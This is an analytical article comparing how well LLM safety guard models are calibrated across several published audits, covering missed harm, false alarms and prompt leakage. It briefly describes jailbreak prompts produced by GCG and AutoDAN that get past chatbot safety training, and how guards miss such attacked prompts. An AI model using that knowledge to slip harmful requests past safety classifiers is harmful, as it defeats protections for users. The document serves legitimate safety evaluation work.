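In the audit by Liu and colleagues, ECE often exceeds the ceiling set by the error rate. SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts include no safe prompts, so the miss rate on each set is also the error rate. The first Llama Guard misses 13.0% of SimpleSafetyTests with an ECE of 32.6%, and 49.8% of the HarmBench prompts with an ECE of 68.1%.

The problem extends beyond those two sets. The paper's appendix gives the three Llama Guards' false positive and false negative rates on all eleven datasets, and the number of safe and unsafe items in each, which is enough to calculate the error rates. ECE is higher than the error rate in 27 of the 33 model-dataset combinations. The excess is at most about 6 percentage points on datasets with both safe and unsafe items, and close to 20 on the two unsafe-only sets.

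One explanation for an ECE above the error rate is that the guards are underconfident on part of the data. An item in an underconfident bin can add more to ECE than to the error rate, but the difference is at most 0.5 per item because confidence is never below 50%. The share of items in such bins must therefore be at least twice the gap between ECE and the error rate. For the first Llama Guard, this means at least 39% of the SimpleSafetyTests prompts and 37% of the HarmBench prompts.

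The details look strange, though. To reach an ECE of 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts, Llama Guard would have to be nearly certain about the prompts it misses, while its confidence on the underconfident group averaged no more than about 64%. A guard could behave this way on unusual prompts, but it would also have to show a weaker form of the same pattern on most of the other datasets.

The other explanation is that the error rates and the ECEs came from different decision rules. One rule might use the word the guard writes, and the other might use whichever label has the larger rescaled score. The two rules can disagree if, for example, the tokenizer splits "unsafe" into pieces and the software reads the score of the wrong piece.

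Results on BeaverTails make this explanation more likely. Liu and colleagues' error rates imply that Llama Guard 3 mislabels 27.2% of the replies, and Pinneri and Louizos found 27.6%. But the ECE is 32.3% in the first paper and 25.6% in the second, and Lek and colleagues measured 26.6%. If the guard makes about the same mistakes in each study, the difference in ECE probably comes from how the researchers computed the confidences or the underlying labels.

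The paper doesn't specify which rule produced which figures. Liu and colleagues released their code, which should contain the answer, but the question is open for now. If the error rates describe the guards as people normally run them, and the guards are overconfident throughout, then the audit's ECEs for the Llama Guard family are too high by at least the amount by which they exceed the error rates. The finding of overconfidence would still hold, since two other groups also found it, with ECEs no higher than the error rates.

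### Missed harm

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that the guard labels safe (false negatives), and the false positive rate is the share of safe items that it labels unsafe (false positives).

The Llama Guard models mostly err by failing to flag unsafe content. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the first Llama Guard misses 60.9% of the unsafe prompts and flags 2.4% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 misses fewer unsafe prompts, 34.9%, but flags slightly more safe ones, 4.4%. Across the nine datasets with both safe and unsafe items, Liu and colleagues report a higher false negative rate than false positive rate in 26 of 27 cases. The exception is Llama Guard 3 on the HarmBench responses, where it flags 35.3% of the safe replies and misses 3.7% of the unsafe ones.

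Liu and colleagues infer from these rates that the guards are overconfident when they label something safe, but error rates don't measure confidence. A guard could label many unsafe prompts safe and still be well calibrated, if it gave those labels 55% confidence and 55% of its labels at that confidence were correct. The two rates also don't account for how common unsafe prompts are, which affects how far an operator can trust each label.

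Calibration depends on how often the guard is wrong when it gives each label. The last two columns of the table below show these error rates for Llama Guard 3, calculated from the published rates and the size of each dataset.

| Prompt set | Unsafe prompts in the set | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged | "Safe" labels that are wrong | "Unsafe" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
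| ToxicChat | 13% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 7% | 41% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 21.5% | 9.2% | 10% | 21% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 34.9% | 4.4% | 22% | 8% |
| XSTest | 44% | 18.0% | 2.8% | 13% | 4% |
| Aegis | 65% | 43.3% | 2.4% | 45% | 2% |

Llama Guard 3 misses half of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, yet only 7% of its "safe" labels there are wrong, because most of the prompts are safe. Of its "unsafe" labels, 41% are wrong. On the Aegis prompts, however, nearly half of its "safe" labels are wrong and almost all of its "unsafe" labels are right.

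If the guard gives both labels with around 95% confidence, it is badly overconfident about "unsafe" on ToxicChat and about "safe" on Aegis. For an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless, the "unsafe" scores are probably the bigger concern, even though this guard is best known for missing harm.

Hu also found, on different data, that the models were more likely to miss a harmful item than to flag a benign one. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and flagged 4.8% of the benign ones. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 50.2% and flagged 3.8%. Some of ShieldGemma's misses occur because its policy covers only four kinds of harm, while BeaverTails has fourteen harm categories. ShieldGemma's estimate of the probability that a reply breaks its policy could therefore be accurate and still be a poor estimate of whether the reply is labeled unsafe in BeaverTails.

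### False alarms on harmless prompts

WildGuard, by contrast, makes both kinds of mistake at similar rates. In Hu's results, it missed 10.9% of the harmful items and flagged 13.1% of the benign ones. It does much worse on benign prompts that look harmful.

Lek and colleagues tested this with PHTest. They kept only the prompts its makers had marked harmless and left out the controversial ones, so every flag counts as a false alarm.

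| Guard model | Harmless prompts flagged (%) | ECE on PHTest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0 | 12.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| WildGuard | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1 | 65.4 |

WildGuard flags nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts in PHTest, and the smaller Granite Guardian flags almost three quarters. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard raise the fewest false alarms, but they also miss the most harm on other test sets. Qwen3Guard's figure comes from its strict mode, which can only raise the number of flags. These rates don't predict how often the guards would flag ordinary traffic, because PHTest's prompts are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones.

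ECE again exceeds the ceiling for twelve of the thirteen guards in the study, and here underconfidence is a natural explanation. The largest ShieldGemma is right on 98% of the prompts, so nearly all of its ECE must come from correct labels that it gave with low confidence.

A test set with only safe items will make even a well-calibrated guard look underconfident. Suppose a guard labels 100 messages safe with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are safe, so it is perfectly calibrated. A test set that keeps the 90 safe messages and drops the 10 unsafe ones would give the same guard an ECE of 10%, because the guard would be right every time but only 90% confident.

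Hu reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chat model that flags 85% of benign items, has an ECE of 3.0% on the harmful half of a dataset and 73.0% on the benign half. PHTest is therefore good evidence about false alarms but weaker evidence about calibration in general. The smallest Granite Guardian is a clear exception, since it is wrong on most of the prompts and must be overconfident to have an ECE of 65.4%.

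### Mistakes above 90% confidence

A review of doubtful cases misses confident mistakes, which Lek and colleagues count directly. Their overconfident error rate is the share of all test items that a guard labels wrongly with a confidence above 90%. The toy guard from the first section, with 14 confident mistakes in 100 messages, would have a rate of 14%, compared with 1.6% for a calibrated guard with the same confidences.

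Lek and colleagues plot this rate against ECE. LLaDA-Guard is low on both. Qwen3Guard is substantially higher on both, even though it is among the best at ranking unsafe items above safe ones.

A calibrated guard gets fewer than one in ten labels wrong when its confidence is above 90%, so a rate of confident mistakes above 10% proves overconfidence, unless it is due to chance. A low rate proves much less because it is a share of all items. A guard that rarely goes above 90% confidence will make few confident mistakes even if it is usually wrong when it does. Like ECE, the rate also doesn't reveal the extreme errors that probably cause Llama Guard 4's high NLL.

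The BeaverTails figures from Pinneri and Louizos allow a rough estimate of how many confident mistakes Llama Guard 3 makes. If its mean confidence is 98%, it falls short of certainty by 2 points on average, so at most a fifth of the replies can have a confidence of 90% or less. Even if the guard got all of those replies wrong, it would still make 7 or 8 mistakes per 100 replies with confidence above 90%. If it got half of them wrong, which is already pessimistic for a two-way choice, it would make 17 or 18.

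The guards' confidence is sometimes lower on false alarms. Lek and colleagues also ran the guards on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Granite Guardian flagged 20 of them with an average confidence of about 68%, so sending everything below 90% to a reviewer would probably have caught most of these. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged five each, with average confidence of about 78% and 80% respectively, though WildGuard flagged one with 99.4% confidence.

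These counts are too small to rank the guards, and the pattern doesn't carry over to PHTest. There the smallest Granite Guardian has an accuracy of 27.9% and an ECE of 65.4%, so its average confidence is about 93%. A reviewer who saw only low-confidence cases would miss many of those false alarms, leaving harmless prompts blocked.

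## Can a guard model with a high F1 score be poorly calibrated?

Yes, because F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, while expected calibration error also depends on the scores themselves. Other neural networks can also predict well but give unreliable probabilities, and Wang (2023) surveys work on this problem in *Calibration in Deep Learning*.

In practice, though, guards with a higher F1 tend to have a lower ECE. The figures for the best-known example of a guard with a high F1 and poor calibration are inconsistent with each other.

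### Changing the probabilities without changing F1

Temperature scaling gives the cleanest demonstration, since it changes a guard's probabilities but none of its labels at 0.5. When Pinneri and Louizos applied a temperature of 5 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, its ECE fell from 25.6% to 17.4%, while its F1 stayed at 74.9%. (That F1 appears to be for the "safe" label. The accuracy figures imply about 69% for the "unsafe" label, which temperature scaling doesn't change either.)

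Llama Guard 3's F1 of 74.9% depends only on its labels, so it would stay the same if the model's probabilities were much better or much worse. The model labels 72.4% of these replies correctly. If it gave every label a confidence of 72.4%, its ECE would be zero. If it gave every label a confidence of 100%, its ECE would be 27.6%, which is its error rate.

Retraining can improve a guard's F1 score while worsening its calibration. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned several guards to give similar scores to reworded versions of the same reply. For the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.3% and F1 from 80.6% to 81.2%, but ECE rose from 8.7% to 13.0%. The retrained model was probably underconfident, because a fitted temperature of 0.57, which sharpens probabilities, cut its ECE to 4.5%.

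### How F1 and ECE compare across guards

Lek and colleagues report F1, AUPRC and ECE for thirteen guards, but the averages cover different data. The F1 and AUPRC averages use six datasets that contain both safe and unsafe items. The ECE average also includes PHTest, which has only harmless prompts. The last column of the table below leaves PHTest out.

| Guard model | AUPRC (%) | F1 (%) | ECE, seven datasets (%) | ECE, six datasets (%) |
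|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6 | 82.3 | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Qwen3Guard has the highest AUPRC of all thirteen guards, but the other four guards in the table have a lower ECE. Granite Guardian has almost the same F1 as Qwen3Guard, and its ECE on the six datasets is about a quarter lower. Llama Guard 3 also has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard, although its F1 is almost five points lower.

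Llama Guard 3 also has a lower published average ECE than WildGuard despite its lower F1, but only because that average includes PHTest. On the other six datasets, WildGuard does better on both measures.

Across all thirteen guards, a higher F1 usually goes with a lower ECE. Ranking them from best to worst on each measure across the six datasets gives a rank correlation of 0.83 (identical orders would give 1). We'd expect this if most guards are overconfident, because their ECE then can't exceed their error rate. A guard can therefore have a low ECE just because it makes few errors, even if it is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

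### A low F1 with a low calibration error

Single datasets separate the two measures more sharply than the averages do. These are five of the results that Lek and colleagues report on ToxicChat:

| Guard model | AUPRC (%) | F1 (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.5 | 77.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.8 | 68.9 | 12.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.9 | 54.0 | 7.7 |
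| ShieldGemma 27B | 63.7 | 30.2 | 4.2 |

The largest ShieldGemma has nearly the same ECE as LLaDA-Guard, but its F1 is 47 points lower. Qwen3Guard and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma have nearly the same F1, but Qwen3Guard's ECE is almost five times as high.

The largest ShieldGemma has an F1 of 30% and an ECE of 4.2% on ToxicChat. Both are possible because 87% of the prompts are safe in the version that Liu and colleagues used. A guard that labeled every prompt safe with 87% confidence would be right 87% of the time, so its ECE would be zero.

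ShieldGemma comes fairly close to doing this. If at least half of the prompts it flags are unsafe, an F1 of 30.2% means that it catches only 18% to 22% of the unsafe prompts. Its accuracy would still be 87% to 90%, and it would flag at most about 160 prompts. Even if it flagged all 160 with 95% confidence and only half were unsafe, they would add only 2.5 percentage points to the ECE. The low ECE therefore mainly reflects the "safe" labels and gives little information about how far an operator can trust an "unsafe" label.

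ShieldGemma's low F1 also exaggerates its weakness, because F1 depends on the threshold, here 0.5. The largest ShieldGemma ranks the ToxicChat prompts slightly better than Llama Guard 3 does and has a lower ECE, yet its F1 is 24 points lower. A lower threshold would probably close much of that gap.

A threshold of 0.5 is usually too high to get the best F1 from calibrated probabilities. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of unsafe items. Flagging one more item with an unsafe probability of $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 whenever $2p$ is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. If a calibrated guard can reach an F1 of at most 0.6, its best threshold is 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss items worth flagging.

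Qwen3Guard probably has the opposite problem on ToxicChat. Its AUPRC is the second highest of the thirteen guards compared, but its F1 is well below LLaDA-Guard's. Many harmless prompts may have scores above 0.5 because "controversial" counts as unsafe in this comparison. This kind of miscalibration affects F1 because it moves items across the threshold, whereas scores that are too extreme but on the correct side don't change F1.

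### WildGuard on attacked prompts

Liu and colleagues' main example of a high F1 score with poor calibration is WildGuard on 602 prompts from HarmBench. Attack methods such as GCG and AutoDAN produced many of these prompts by automatically searching for wording that gets past a chatbot's safety training. WildGuard's F1 for prompt classification was 92.8%, the best of the guards tested, but its ECE was 34.9%.

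The two figures are hard to reconcile. Write $TP$ for the number of unsafe prompts that the guard catches, $TN$ for the number of safe prompts that it labels safe, and $E$ for the number of wrong labels of either kind. The F1 score, $F$, is then

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+E}, \quad\text{so}\quad E = \frac{2\,TP\,(1-F)}{F}$$

The error rate is $E$ divided by the total number of prompts, $TP + TN + E$. For a given F1, it is highest when $TN$ is zero:

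$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac{E}{TP+E} \;=\; \frac{2(1-F)}{2-F}$$

An F1 of 0.928 limits the error rate to 0.144/1.072, or 13.4%, which is about 80 wrong labels among 602 prompts. Overconfidence alone therefore can't produce an ECE of 34.9% here.

The same formula limits the ECE that overconfidence can produce in any guard with a high F1. The limit is 33% at an F1 of 0.8 and 18% at 0.9, and it drops below 10% once F1 passes about 0.947.

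Underconfidence could in principle account for the rest of WildGuard's 34.9%, but at least 43% of the prompts would have to be in underconfident bins. That minimum assumes WildGuard labels all of those prompts correctly with a confidence of only 50%. If its confidence on them averaged 60%, the minimum would be 54%.

Another result from the same audit makes this unlikely. Liu and colleagues also applied contextual calibration, which multiplies WildGuard's odds of "unsafe" by about 200. All of the plain HarmBench prompts in the audit are unsafe, and the attacked versions presumably are too. If so, an F1 of 92.8% means that WildGuard flagged 86.6% of them. The correction would raise the unsafe probability of every flagged prompt to at least 99.5%, which leaves almost no calibration error on those prompts. Even if the unflagged prompts were as badly calibrated as possible, the ECE after correction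 couldn't exceed about 14%, but Liu and colleagues measured 26.2%.

The figures could be consistent, but only if at least 14% of the set were safe prompts that WildGuard labelled correctly. That would be odd for a collection of attempts to get harmful answers.

Another possibility is that the ECE calculation used response labels by mistake, because HarmBench's own labels concern responses. Center for AI Safety's *HarmBench-Mistral-7b-val-cls*, a classifier built for the benchmark, judges what a chatbot generated. With response labels, many of the correct answers would have been "safe", since only 45% of the responses in the audit's main HarmBench set are harmful. But pushing WildGuard further toward "unsafe" should then have raised its ECE, and instead the ECE fell from 34.9% to 26.2%.

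The most likely explanation is that the F1 and the ECE came from different decision rules, which would also fit the Llama Guard figures in this audit. One of the figures could also be wrong. If the ECE is right, and if all the prompts are unsafe and WildGuard is overconfident throughout, then it must miss at least 34.9% of them, and its F1 can't be higher than 78.9%. The ECE after contextual calibration would also make sense if WildGuard labelled about a quarter of the prompts safe with such high confidence that even multiplying the odds by 200 didn't change the label.

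On that reading, WildGuard misses a third of the attacked prompts with high confidence. This would be a serious weakness, but the F1 score would reflect much of it. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right, so this example isn't enough on its own to support the argument.

Lek and colleagues' results on SafeRLHF are less dramatic but more reliable. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 89.7% and an ECE of 11.4%. Lek and colleagues kept only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe reply, so roughly half of the 1,000 items should be unsafe. At that base rate, this F1 implies an error rate between 9.3% and 11.5%. The ECE is close to the top of this range, which suggests that Qwen3Guard gives nearly all of its labels, including the wrong ones, a confidence close to 100%.

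The 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian has a similar F1 of 91.6% on the same data, but an ECE of only 4.3%. That is about half its error rate, which must be between 7.7% and 9.2%. Its confidence is probably lower on some of the labels it gets wrong, so a reviewer who checks its least confident labels has a better chance of finding its mistakes.

### Which measures to report together

Liu and colleagues want developers to measure calibration whenever they release a new guard model. Reporting ECE with F1 would be better than reporting F1 alone, but readers need a few more figures to interpret either number.

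The error rate is the most useful addition, and it is easy to calculate. Overconfidence can produce an ECE of at most 11% in a guard that is wrong 11% of the time, but up to 30% in one that is wrong 30% of the time, so an ECE of 11% means something different for each. An error rate computed from the same verdicts as the ECE would also have made the problem with WildGuard's figures easy to spot.

F1 should be reported with precision, recall and the threshold. A guard with an F1 of 30% might miss four in five unsafe prompts, or it might catch all of them but be wrong on more than four in five of its flags. An operator would notice the first problem in harmful answers and the second in complaints from blocked users. AUPRC helps show whether another threshold might work better, as one probably would for the largest ShieldGemma on ToxicChat.

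A guard model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities are uninformative. The Brier score penalizes such probabilities, but interpreting it requires the base rate. On ToxicChat, where 12.7% of items are unsafe, a guard that always gave 12.7% as its unsafe probability would have a Brier score of 0.111. The same strategy would score 0.25 on a dataset where half of the items are unsafe. A Brier score of 0.10 is therefore strong on a balanced dataset but poor on ToxicChat.

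## Does calibration differ between prompts and responses?

Calibration differs between prompts and responses, but neither is consistently worse. On ordinary benchmarks, some guards have larger calibration errors on prompts and others on responses, and much of the difference comes from how many unsafe items each test set contains. When attackers rewrite prompts to get past a chatbot's safety training, all six guards that Liu and colleagues tested on both tasks have much larger errors on the prompts than on the replies. A guard's score for a reply can also rise because the user's message is harmful, even when the reply isn't.

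### Ordinary benchmarks

The table gives ECE in percent for those six guards. The second column leaves out the two prompt sets that contain no safe items.

| Guard model | Prompts, seven sets | Prompts, five mixed sets | Responses, four sets | WildGuardMix prompts | WildGuardMix responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 14.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 26.8 | 12.8 |
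| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 11.1 |
| Aegis Guard, strict | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 | 8.0 | 29.3 |
| Aegis Guard, lenient | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 15.9 |

Going by the published averages, Llama Guard 3 is worse calibrated on responses, and the first Llama Guard is worse calibrated on prompts. Across all six guards, the average calibration error is almost the same for prompts (21.1%) and responses (22.4%).

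Without the two unsafe-only prompt sets, all six guards have a higher ECE on responses than on prompts. This is weak evidence that calibration differs between the two, because the prompts and responses mostly come from different datasets with different labelling rules, and two of the four response sets, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, are hard for nearly every guard. If we also leave out those two, only the Aegis Guards still have a higher ECE on responses.

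### The same conversations, judged twice

WildGuardMix gives a fairer comparison because its 1,725 test conversations have separate labels for the prompt and the response. On this dataset, the three Llama Guards and WildGuard have a lower ECE on responses than on prompts, while both Aegis Guards have a higher one. The strict Aegis Guard's ECE rises from 8.0% on prompts to 29.3% on responses.

But about 44% of the prompts in these conversations are unsafe, compared with only 17% of the replies, because chatbots refuse many harmful requests. Liu and colleagues published enough error rates for the Llama Guards to show how much this difference matters.

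| Guard model and task | Unsafe items missed (%) | Safe items flagged (%) | All labels that are wrong (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 60.9 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 67.3 | 0.8 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 43.6 | 3.6 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 41.5 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 34.9 | 4.4 | 17.7 | 20.5 |
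| Llama Guard 3, responses | 35.6 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 11.1 |

Llama Guard 3 is hardly any better at judging responses than prompts. In both tasks, it misses about 35% of the unsafe items and flags about 4% of the safe ones. Its share of wrong labels is still half as large for responses, because fewer of them are unsafe, and its ECE is lower by nearly the same proportion. If 44% of the responses had been unsafe, the same miss and false-alarm rates would have produced 17.5% wrong labels, almost the same as for prompts. This guard's apparent advantage on responses is therefore probably due to the lower share of unsafe items, and the other two Llama Guards follow the same pattern.

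A guard that flags too much should show the opposite pattern, because a test set with more safe items gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. That would explain the strict Aegis Guard's results. There are no published error rates to confirm this, but contextual calibration provides a rough check, since it shifts all of a guard's scores toward one label. It shifts the strict Aegis Guard's scores toward "safe", which cut the ECE on WildGuardMix responses from 29.3% to 16.3% but raised it on the prompts from 8.0% to 12.4%. For Llama Guard 2, it multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by roughly a hundred on both prompts and responses. The ECE fell from 26.8% to 15.3% on the prompts but rose from 12.8% to 32.8% on the responses.

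An operator therefore shouldn't fit a correction on prompts and apply it to responses, even when both come from the same conversations. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. Their advice about prompts may partly reflect their test sets, two of which contain only unsafe prompts, so shifting predictions toward "unsafe" improves the results on them.

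The gap between the base rates of harmful prompts and harmful replies may be much wider in real traffic than in WildGuardMix. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven open chat models. They took 53% of the prompts from lists of malicious prompts, but 3.66% of the 41,944 replies were harmful. On the test portion, 17% of Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" labels for replies were correct, compared with 50% of WildGuard's.

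Llama Guard 3's precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 8% of the safe replies, but safe replies outnumbered harmful ones by 27 to 1, so most of its flags were false alarms. Some of these may come from a difference in definitions, because Mishra and colleagues count a reply as harmful only if it complies with a malicious request. They didn't measure calibration, but if Llama Guard 3 was as confident here as it usually is, its "unsafe" scores on the replies it flagged were far too high.

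### Do the newer audits agree?

Five of the thirteen guards that Lek and colleagues tested have a higher average ECE on responses than on prompts: the three ShieldGemma models, Llama Guard 3 and, by a small margin, Llama Guard 4. The other eight, including WildGuard and all the Qwen3Guard models, have a higher average ECE on prompts.

This split is roughly what one would expect from the base rates. The five guards miss harm most often, and about half of the items in the response sets SafeRLHF and BeaverTails are unsafe, compared with 13% to 44% in the prompt sets. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has an average calibration error of 7.3% on prompts and 16.0% on responses. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which flags more readily, averages 15.6% on prompts and 8.9% on responses.

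In that study, all thirteen guards have a lower ECE on XSTest-Response, a set of chatbots' replies, than on XSTest, a set of prompts, some of which only look dangerous. The average is 3.6% on the replies and 11.5% on the prompts. Judging replies may have a real advantage, since a prompt that only looks dangerous gets a harmless answer, which removes the ambiguity. The two sets probably differ in base rate too, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

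Hu's datasets are balanced, so base rates can't explain differences in calibration between them, but the per-dataset results cover only general-purpose chat models, not guards. Five of the six chat models have a higher ECE on BeaverTails replies than on either XSTest or WildGuardMix prompts. OLMo-2 7B is the most extreme, with an ECE of 44.6% on the replies and about 10% on each set of prompts. It misses 94% of the harmful replies. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, with an ECE of 21.8% on the replies and 46.4% on the XSTest prompts, where it flags 97% of the benign items. Even at a fixed base rate, whether a model is worse calibrated on prompts or replies depends on the dataset and on which mistakes the model tends to make.

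### Attacked inputs

Liu and colleagues tested the guards on the attacked HarmBench prompts and on various chatbots' replies to them. The table compares the results with those for plain HarmBench requests. The last two columns cover almost the same replies, but the guard saw them with different versions of the request.

| Guard model | ECE, plain prompts | ECE, attacked prompts | ECE, replies shown with plain prompts | ECE, replies shown with attacked prompts |
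|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Guard, strict | 50.5 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Guard, lenient | 59.4 | 54.4 | 18.0 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Mean | 37.2 | 50.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |

On attacked inputs, every guard has a higher ECE on the prompts than on the replies, by between 19 and 42 percentage points. The means are 50.8% and 20.5%. (The paper prints 54.0% as its average for prompts, which matches the mean of the other five guards without WildGuard. The conclusion is the same either way.)

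Part of this gap is again due to the base rate. The attacked prompts presumably all ask for something harmful, while only about 45% of the replies are harmful. If a guard missed the same share of harmful items in both tasks and had no false positives, its error rate would be 2.2 times as high on the prompts as on the replies. The mean ECE is 2.5 times as high on the prompts.

The base rate can't be the full explanation, though. Llama Guard 3 misses only 2.1% of the plain HarmBench prompts and 3.7% of the harmful replies. If the attacked prompts are all unsafe and the model is overconfident throughout, its ECE of 46.2% on them means it misses at least 46%. That would be a failure to recognise rewritten requests. WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% is harder to interpret because it conflicts with the F1 score the same audit reports for the same prompts.

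Attacks don't make every guard's calibration worse. The first Llama Guard was already very poorly calibrated on plain HarmBench prompts, and both Aegis Guards have a somewhat lower ECE on attacked prompts than on plain ones, although the two sets contain different requests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that attacked prompts differ more from ordinary text than the replies do. This conjecture is sensible because an attack has to disguise the request, while the chatbot usually answers in normal language, whether it complies or refuses. The last two columns of the table fit this explanation, since replacing the plain request with the attacked one changes the mean ECE on the replies by less than two points.

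To test whether long prompts explained the poor calibration, the paper also divided the attacked prompts into three groups by length and measured the three Llama Guards on each. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 49.6% on the shortest prompts, 46.7% on the middle group and 33.4% on the longest. The first Llama Guard's ECE was highest on the middle group, at 76.5%, and lowest on the longest prompts, at 66.2%. The paper describes the results as similar across lengths, which understates the variation for Llama Guard 3. The results still make length an unlikely explanation, but they don't show which feature of the attacked prompts is responsible.

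### Who wrote the reply

Like WildGuard, some other guards have an ECE that varies widely with the chatbot that wrote the replies. Liu and colleagues compared ten chatbots' replies to attacked HarmBench requests. The first Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2's replies to 49.4% on Solar's, and Llama Guard 2's ranged from 5.8% on Qwen's to 39.4% on Zephyr's. MD-Judge had the narrowest range, from 14.4% to 26.2%.

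Each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 replies, so the pattern across guards is more informative than any single result. Seven of the nine guards have their lowest ECE on Qwen's replies. Averaged over all nine guards, ECE is 13.7% on Qwen's replies and 30.1% on Starling's. But every guard judged the same replies against the same labels, so a few difficult or mislabelled replies could explain some of this agreement.

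The base rate probably also explains the results on Llama 2's replies. The first Llama Guard, which rarely flags anything, has its lowest ECE on them, and the strict Aegis Guard has its highest, at 40.8%. We'd expect this if Llama 2 refused most of the requests, leaving few harmful replies to miss and many safe ones to flag by mistake.

The paper attributes the variation partly to training data. Llama Guard and Aegis Guard were each trained on replies from a single model or family, while WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on a more varied mix. The guards with varied training data do have lower average ECE across the ten chatbots, at about 19% to 20%, compared with 25% to 32% for the Llama Guards and Aegis Guards. But their ECE isn't more consistent between chatbots. WildGuard's varies by 28 points, more than Llama Guard 3's.

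Guards look much better calibrated on replies from commercial models. On GPT-4's replies to the attacked requests, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0%, and on Claude 2's replies, only the strict Aegis Guard exceeded 4%. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacks mostly failed, so the guards were judging clear refusals. An operator whose chatbot nearly always refuses might measure an equally low ECE without learning how well calibrated the guard is on the rare replies that comply. On GPT-3.5's replies, however, the ECE ranged from zero for Llama Guard 3 to 39.1% for the first Llama Guard.

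Two other studies suggest that the writer matters, although they measured errors rather than calibration. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe replies in different styles without changing their content. Human annotators gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. When the replies read like stories, ShieldGemma missed 70% of the harmful ones instead of 50%, and WildGuard missed 12% instead of 2%, a difference of only five replies. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged more of the safe replies, 18% compared with 12%.

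*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a much larger set of 6,642 human labels on replies from four chatbots under attack. The automatic judges tested, including Llama Guard 3 and an Aegis Guard, were on average only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the chatbot and the attack. The title overstates this a little, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals.

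### When the prompt leaks into the response score

Prompt leakage occurs when changing only the prompt changes the verdict on a reply. Two experiments measured it directly.

Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix and replaced every reply with a single space. A blank reply is harmless, so the guard should classify it as safe whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16% after unsafe ones. For the two earlier Llama Guards, the average fell from about 62% to 29% and from 63% to 21.5%.

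When a reply is blank, a calibrated guard may fall back on the prompt, since harmful replies are more common after harmful prompts. But the dataset limits how high the resulting unsafe probability should be. WildGuardMix has 754 unsafe prompts and 285 unsafe replies, so even if every unsafe reply followed an unsafe prompt, only 38% of unsafe prompts would lead to one. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank replies an average unsafe probability of 84%, more than twice that limit. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, the limit would be about 7%.

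Lek and colleagues used real replies instead of blanks. They attached each of 250 safe replies to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and had the guard classify the reply both times. The table shows how much the results rose when the prompt was unsafe.

| Guard model | Rise in average unsafe probability | Rise in share of replies labelled unsafe (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.39 | 42.4 |
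| WildGuard | 0.29 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.21 | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.14 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.10 | 6.0 |
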